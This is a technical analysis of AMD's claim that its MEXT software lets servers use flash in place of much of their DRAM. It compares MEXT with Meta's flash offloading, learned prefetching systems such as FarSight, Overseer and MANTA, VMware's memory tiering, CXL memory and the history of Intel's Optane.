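AMD's report of 20% more usable memory implies the 17% figure for its servers, which is within the range Meta achieved with flash. Meta's system used Linux's ordinary records of recent use, rather than a neural network, to select pages to move out, and brought them back when programs accessed them. The measure of waiting time is now part of Linux, and Meta has released its control software as open source. A customer who wants 20% more memory could try Meta's method before paying for MEXT.

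### From simple rules to neural networks

Saving half the DRAM would require software to move many more frequently used pages out of DRAM and hide the resulting waits by predicting which pages will be needed. Researchers worked on this kind of prediction for years before MEXT. In *Learning Memory Access Patterns* (2018), Hashemi, Swersky and colleagues treated it much like predicting the next word in a sentence. Their neural networks chose from a fixed list of possible answers and clearly beat the prefetching rules used in processors on several benchmark datasets. But they predicted what to load into a processor's small caches, where a miss causes a much shorter delay than a read from flash.

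Hasan Al Maruf and Mosharaf Chowdhury improved the rules with Leap, which they presented in 2020. Leap looks for trends in a program's page use, such as pages used in order or at regular distances. According to Huang and colleagues, it works poorly when the order depends on the data the program is processing.

The neural network in FarSight predicts which link a program will follow, rather than a memory address. Suppose a page holds one person in a family tree, with links to three children on other pages. The model predicts "the second child", and a table attached to the page records where the second child was the last time the program went there. If the program restarts with its data at different addresses, the table changes but the model still works.

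Smerdon says that training models in advance is not practical. FarSight instead trains one model for each application beforehand, on the grounds that training during a run adds too much overhead. A model trained on a graph of 10,000 points also worked on graphs of 4 to 16 million points. On those larger graphs, programs ran on average 1.9 times as fast as with FastSwap, a system that uses Linux's prefetching rules. MEXT's approach saves customers the work of preparing a model for each program, but its models have much less time to learn.

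FarSight was at best 3.6 times as fast as FastSwap. Between 67% and 97% of the pages it fetched were useful, a lower share than FastSwap's. FastSwap fetches pages only when it detects a clear sequence, so the pages it fetches are usually useful, but it misses most opportunities to fetch them. On MCF, a benchmark that solves a transport-planning problem, FarSight fetched 15 times as many pages as FastSwap and 13 times as many useful ones.

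The same team later reported a much smaller gain for Memix, a system with nearly the same design, which ran at most 42% faster than existing systems (Huang, Guo and Zhang, 2025, *An Early Exploration of Deep-Learning-Driven Prefetching for Far Memory*). The team tested Memix on three of the four programs used for FarSight, including MCF, and on the same types of processor. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 3.6-fold result may depend heavily on the settings.

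Huang and colleagues also say their method cannot predict memory use in programs that rely on a hash function, a formula that scatters records across memory. The formula determines where the next record is, regardless of which records the program used before. Redis and Memcached both use hash functions to find records. MEXT reported that both programs kept 94–96% of their speed with half the DRAM, but much of that result probably came from pages that stayed cold.

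### Prediction with pages on a drive

*Neural Memory Orchestration* (Zizov and Morose, 2026) reports tests of Overseer on real hardware. Overseer is closer to MEXT because it fetches pages from a drive. After every 64 page faults in a program, a transformer predicts the next 64. The researchers compared Overseer with Linux's own prefetching on two programs that needed more memory than the computer had, and ran each test 30 times.

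The first program read a large table of data in an irregular order. Overseer reduced its average running time from 35.5 to 23 seconds but prevented only 27% of the faults that required a read from the drive. The second program multiplied large matrices, a much more regular task. Overseer reduced its running time from about 450 to 60 seconds and prevented about 90% of such faults.

In the earlier example of a program that needs flash once every 1,000 memory accesses, prediction had to prevent 89% of the waits to keep 95% of full-DRAM speed. Overseer reached 89% on one program and fell far short on the other. Linux's prefetching was already active in the comparison, so the two together would have prevented a larger share of the waits than Overseer's figures show. Zizov and Morose did not run the programs with enough DRAM to hold all their data, so their results do not show how close Overseer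 came to full speed.

Those results came from running the model on a graphics card inside the computer. When the researchers moved it to a small, slower device on the network, many predictions arrived too late. On the first program, faults fell by only about 4%, but running time still fell by 18%, perhaps because a late prediction can start reading a page before the program needs it, which shortens the wait. MEXT could benefit in the same way, in which case counting only the pages that arrive in time would understate the benefit of its predictions.

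### Prediction against better rules

Linux's standard prefetching is easy to beat, and learned models gain less over more advanced rules. In *MANTA*, Freischuetz, Pham and colleagues (2026) added a learned model to ARMS, a rule-based system for memory tiering. They tested eight programs that needed 13–27 GB, using 4–10 GB of fast memory and slower memory that programs could also read directly. MANTA was 12% faster on average than the best rule-based system with 4 GB of fast memory, and 3% faster with 10 GB. Rule-based systems were still faster on some programs. With 4 GB, for example, Memtis ran the database DuckDB 11% faster than MANTA did.

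Prediction helped more when the second kind of memory was slower. On Intel's Optane memory, MANTA was 69% faster than ARMS on average across six programs. Flash is slower still, which suggests that good predictions could help MEXT even more. But a program can read Optane directly, while a page on flash has to be moved back to DRAM before a program can read it.

The learned model in *xTier* also helped most when DRAM was very scarce. It was the fastest system in 14 of 18 tests with at least 15 times as much slow memory as DRAM, but the systems' speeds were generally closer with five times as much. A half-DRAM server has equal amounts of the two, so the choice of which pages to keep in DRAM may matter less there. However, a wrong choice causes a much longer delay, because the server's slow memory is far slower than the memory in these tests, which took only 25% longer to read than DRAM.

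xTier also adjusted quickly when a program switched to a new set of busy pages. It began moving them into DRAM within a few seconds and eventually had 94% of them there. Memtis made little progress for about a minute and then reached 55%. MEXT faces the same problem when a chip-design job moves from one stage to the next.

### What the predictions cost

| System | Slow memory | Time per prediction | Preparation for each program |
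|---|---|---|---|
| FarSight | Another server's memory | Under 0.6 microseconds | Training on a sample run |
| Memix | Another server's memory | 1 microsecond | About 30 minutes on a GPU |
| MANTA | Emulated CXL memory, Optane | About 2 microseconds per page | 8–15 minutes, plus recording 10 runs |
| xTier | DRAM on a second processor | 34 microseconds per page | 15 minutes of recording, 1–2 of training |

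Given these times, MEXT's claim that it makes predictions within microseconds on one core is believable. FarSight has only 2,240 parameters and makes its predictions while the program is waiting for a page, so it needs no extra core. xTier uses less than 4% of one core once its choices have settled, because simple filters discard most pages before they reach the model.

The filters are essential on a large server. MANTA manages memory in 2 MB blocks. If scoring each block takes 2 microseconds, scoring all the blocks in 2 TB would take about 2 seconds. Scoring all 537 million ordinary pages at the same rate would take 18 minutes. MEXT's engine must therefore consider only a small share of the pages, work with larger blocks, or use a much faster method.

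Prediction can take up memory as well as processor time. FarSight's tables need 256 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, or 128 GB on a 2 TB server. FarSight can move the tables for cold pages out of DRAM, but the tables still use space and add traffic. AMD has not said how much DRAM MEXT needs for its own records.

All four systems in the table, and Overseer, use models that the researchers trained beforehand. MEXT says its models learn in less than a second on a working server, which none of these studies tested. *Toward Intelligent Prefetching* (2026), a survey of the field, covers prefetchers that learn as they run and notes that one of them, Pythia, performs below its best during a warm-up phase.

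### VMware's memory tiering

VMware, whose software runs virtual machines, previewed memory tiering, which extends DRAM with NVMe flash drives, in 2024 and fully released it in VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0 in 2025. The preview added one unit of flash for every four of DRAM by default, close to the 20% that AMD's IT department reported. Version 9.0 changed the default to equal amounts of flash and DRAM, the same split as in AMD's half-DRAM tests.

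VMware advised keeping the memory that virtual machines actively use to no more than half of the DRAM. On a server with 1 TB of DRAM and 1 TB of flash, that is a quarter of the total. Virtual machines often meet this condition because much of their memory is idle. A database that regularly uses 700 GB would not meet it, even though all 700 GB would fit in DRAM.

For a company that already uses VMware, this feature is a natural alternative to test against MEXT. The company's existing licence may cover the feature, which also runs on servers with Intel processors. MEXT would need to perform better or allow a higher share of active memory to justify a separate licence.

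### Memory attached through CXL

CXL is a standard for connecting extra memory to a server over the type of link that expansion cards use. A program can read this memory directly, without a page miss. Freischuetz and colleagues put the delay at 200–300 nanoseconds, compared with about 100 for ordinary DRAM.

A program that spends all its time on memory accesses can send about one in 28 of them to CXL memory with a 250-nanosecond delay and still keep 95% of its speed. With flash, the limit is one in 9,500. CXL therefore suits programs whose pages are only moderately cold or whose memory use is hard to predict.

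Most CXL devices contain DRAM, so adding memory with them during a shortage still requires buying DRAM chips. One way around this is to use older memory. Huang and colleagues point out that CXL can connect DDR4, the previous generation of DRAM, to a processor designed for DDR5. Another way is to compress the data inside the device. Slides from the conference Future of Memory and Storage (2024) estimate that compression can realistically halve the space cold data takes up, and describe a specification from Google and Meta for low-cost CXL devices that compress data.

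According to the slides, traffic to cold data uses only about 1% of a server's memory bandwidth. A CXL device can easily supply that, but it could still be too much for flash. If one access in 100 caused a separate page miss, prediction would have to prevent 99% of the waits. That percentage would be lower if programs used each page many times after it returned to DRAM.

### Why Optane ended

Intel's Optane, an earlier attempt to fill the gap between DRAM and flash, was cheaper per byte than DRAM and much faster than flash. Some versions fit into DRAM slots. In a test similar to AMD's, *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025), a thesis, compared a Chromebook that used an Optane drive for swap with one that had twice the DRAM. It found that the Optane drive could reduce the system's cost and let users keep more browser tabs open.

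The technology was discontinued because it did not sell well enough. Micron, which had developed it with Intel, withdrew in 2021 because it saw too little demand to justify further investment. Intel announced in July 2022 that it would wind down the business and wrote off $559 million of inventory. The memory modules worked only with certain Intel processors. Lagar-Cavilla and colleagues had warned in 2019 that companies would be slow to adopt memory they could not add to their older servers.

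MEXT avoids part of this problem because it uses ordinary drives, which many companies make, but customers would still depend on AMD to support the software. If AMD stopped, a company that had halved its DRAM could keep using the drives for storage, but it might have to buy the missing DRAM at the market price at that time.

### Which parts of AMD's claim have precedents

The memory expansion of about 20% on AMD's own servers is the easiest part to believe, because Meta saved a similar share of memory by using flash for several applications, under a stricter limit on delays and without learned prediction.

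Neither Google nor Meta has reported halving DRAM across a fleet, and Google's measurements suggest that a typical mix of programs would have too few cold pages to allow it. Halving DRAM is much more plausible for selected programs. At least 43% of memory was cold in a tenth of Google's jobs, and AMD accepts a 5–10% loss of speed that Google and Meta would not. A chip-design program with a similar share of cold memory could plausibly keep 95% of its speed, especially if it repeats the same steps.

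The research on prefetching makes it likely that MEXT's AI engine can help such programs, but it does not show how much. Across just two programs, the share of waits that Overseer prevented ranged from 27% to about 90%.
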